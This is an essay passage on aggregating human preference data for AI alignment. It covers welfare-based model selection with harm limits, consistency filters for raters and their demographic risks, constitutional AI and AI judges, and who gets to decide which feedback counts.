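In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues address what to do with people's preferences after collecting them. They estimate each person's preferences separately, as weights on features of an answer. They then summarize an AI model by how far it shifts those features compared with choosing answers at random. Multiplying each shift by a person's weight on that feature and adding the results gives that person's gain or loss. A developer can look for the model with the highest total welfare, subject to a limit on how much anyone may lose.

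For a single question, if a system gives answer A with probability t, a person who prefers A by u gains

u × (t − ½)

Suppose one user has a u of 3 and another has a u of −1. Total welfare is highest if the system always gives A, in which case the first user gains 1.5 and the second loses 0.5. If the developer lets no user lose more than 0.2, the system can give A at most 70% of the time. The first user then gains 0.6, the second loses 0.2, and the total falls from 1.0 to 0.4.

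Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to 2,387 people's preferences among AI answers. Both ordinary feedback training and the model with the highest total welfare left some people worse off than random answers would have. Harm limits kept everyone's losses within the chosen bound, but average welfare fell as the limits tightened. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people.

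The calculation measures people's welfare by their choices, so it would not correct for adaptive preferences. It also infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. A hurried rater who sometimes picks the wrong answer would therefore seem to care less and count for less in the total.

### Do the labels record preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many raters have no stable preference to record. They suggest four tests: repeating a question, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing answers to related questions. They applied the first two to existing data. In PRISM, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 16.7% of the ratings of equivalent requests worded differently were more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale.

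Their main result relies on another measure, which they calculated for the harm ratings in PluriHarms. They divided the variation in a person's ratings within a topic, such as self-harm, by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings, and treated people with high ratios as inconsistent. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, and filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts.

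That percentage is hard to reconstruct. In the paper's appendix, 17 of the dataset's 150 prompts (11%) flipped when only the more consistent half remained. The headline percentage may be based on fewer prompts, or it may also include the 11 prompts that flipped when only the less consistent half remained.

A high ratio is also weak evidence of carelessness. Li and colleagues chose requests ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should give different ratings within a topic. Someone who rates every question about self-harm as dangerous would look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a researcher's question from a request for instructions. This could partly explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

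### Whom would a filter remove?

Age, race, education, income and politics explained almost none of the inconsistency in these data, which is somewhat reassuring. But the PluriHarms raters all lived in the United States and worked in English. The analysis also left out fatigue, time pressure and first language, so it cannot show how a filter would affect people who are tired, hurried or working in a second language.

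Suppose 20 of 100 raters are in that position and 40% of them fail a consistency test, compared with 10% of the others. The filter removes eight people from each group, and the disadvantaged group's share of the raters falls from 20% to 14%.

Rewording tests are a particular risk for second-language raters, because someone who doesn't know a technical term could fail one despite having a stable opinion. For two pairs of requests with different technical wording, 22% and 24% of raters changed their ratings by more than 30 points, compared with 5% for a third pair. Companies have also screened raters in ways that may exclude second-language speakers. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Anthropic researchers selected people with strong writing skills, and another team relied on raters who agreed closely with experts.

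A filter can also miss the effects of poor conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that checking whether raters agree would not remove a bias they all share because of their working conditions. Similarly, a rater who is tired every day might give the same answer twice because of that tiredness, and one with consistently low expectations would pass every test.

A company would treat raters more fairly if it took a failed test as a reason to examine their working conditions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend realistic deadlines, pay that doesn't penalize careful work, and an "unsure" option. The company could also let raters who fail try again with more time and in their first language. If they then pass, it should keep them and replace their earlier labels. Repeating 5% of the questions would add about $250 to a $5,000 project.

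### Principles and AI judges

Developers can replace many raters with written principles. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes constitutional AI, in which an AI model chooses between answers using a list of principles written by people. A reward model then learns from those choices. This could help with raters' low expectations, because a principle that users should hear about their right to appeal doesn't depend on whether any rater thinks appeals succeed.

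The resulting labels reflect the judgments of the people who wrote the principles. They also reflect how the AI model interprets those principles, which it learned from existing text and often from earlier human feedback. Anthropic's researchers said their first list was written "in a fairly ad-hoc way." The principles in Sana and colleagues' test came from a broader process, in which about 1,000 US adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. But Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and that the wording can affect whether they agree.

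AI judges can reproduce the faults of human ratings. In *GAUGE*, two AI judges matched people's satisfaction scores almost as closely as people matched one another, but those scores were almost no help in telling whether the agent had succeeded. The same two models tracked success much better when they checked the agent's work against the rules for the task. What developers ask a judge to assess, and the evidence they give it, may therefore matter more than whether the judge is human.

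Individual tastes are harder for AI judges to predict. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four judges could predict which parts of personalized research reports real users had liked. The judges had the same background material as the users, but did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

### Who decides which feedback is wrong?

A developer could use any of these corrections to make views it dislikes count for less. For example, the consistency filter made harm judgments stricter, so a company that wanted a more cautious model could adopt it and call it quality control, while a company that wanted a more permissive model could reject it for penalizing careful distinctions.

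One reply is that someone decides how to weight the groups even when the data are left alone. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, ordinary feedback training has the same average effect as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice, so whoever recruits the raters has already decided how much each group counts. The researchers accept that explicit weights and harm limits concentrate power in the people who set them, but argue that others can at least see and contest those decisions.

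This reply works only if companies disclose who their raters are and how they weight them. Deliberate selection is also more dangerous than neglect in one respect, because a company could design a filter that serves its interests on every issue it cares about, while a bias that results from cheap recruitment won't necessarily serve those interests.

Conitzer and colleagues would take some of this power away from developers by choosing representatives through a lottery or an election among the people affected. Somebody would still have to decide who is affected, and the representatives might outvote the same minorities whose preferences are lost in a reward model's averaging.

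The medical repair was less open to this objection because researchers could compare the cost score with laboratory results that the company had not produced. Developers of reward models could get closer to that position by setting their rules for removing or reweighting labels before they see whose opinions would lose influence, and by publishing the results with and without the correction. Adding labels is also easier to defend than deleting them. If a company recruits more raters, or gives existing raters more time and asks them again, the original answers stay in the data and an auditor can see what changed.
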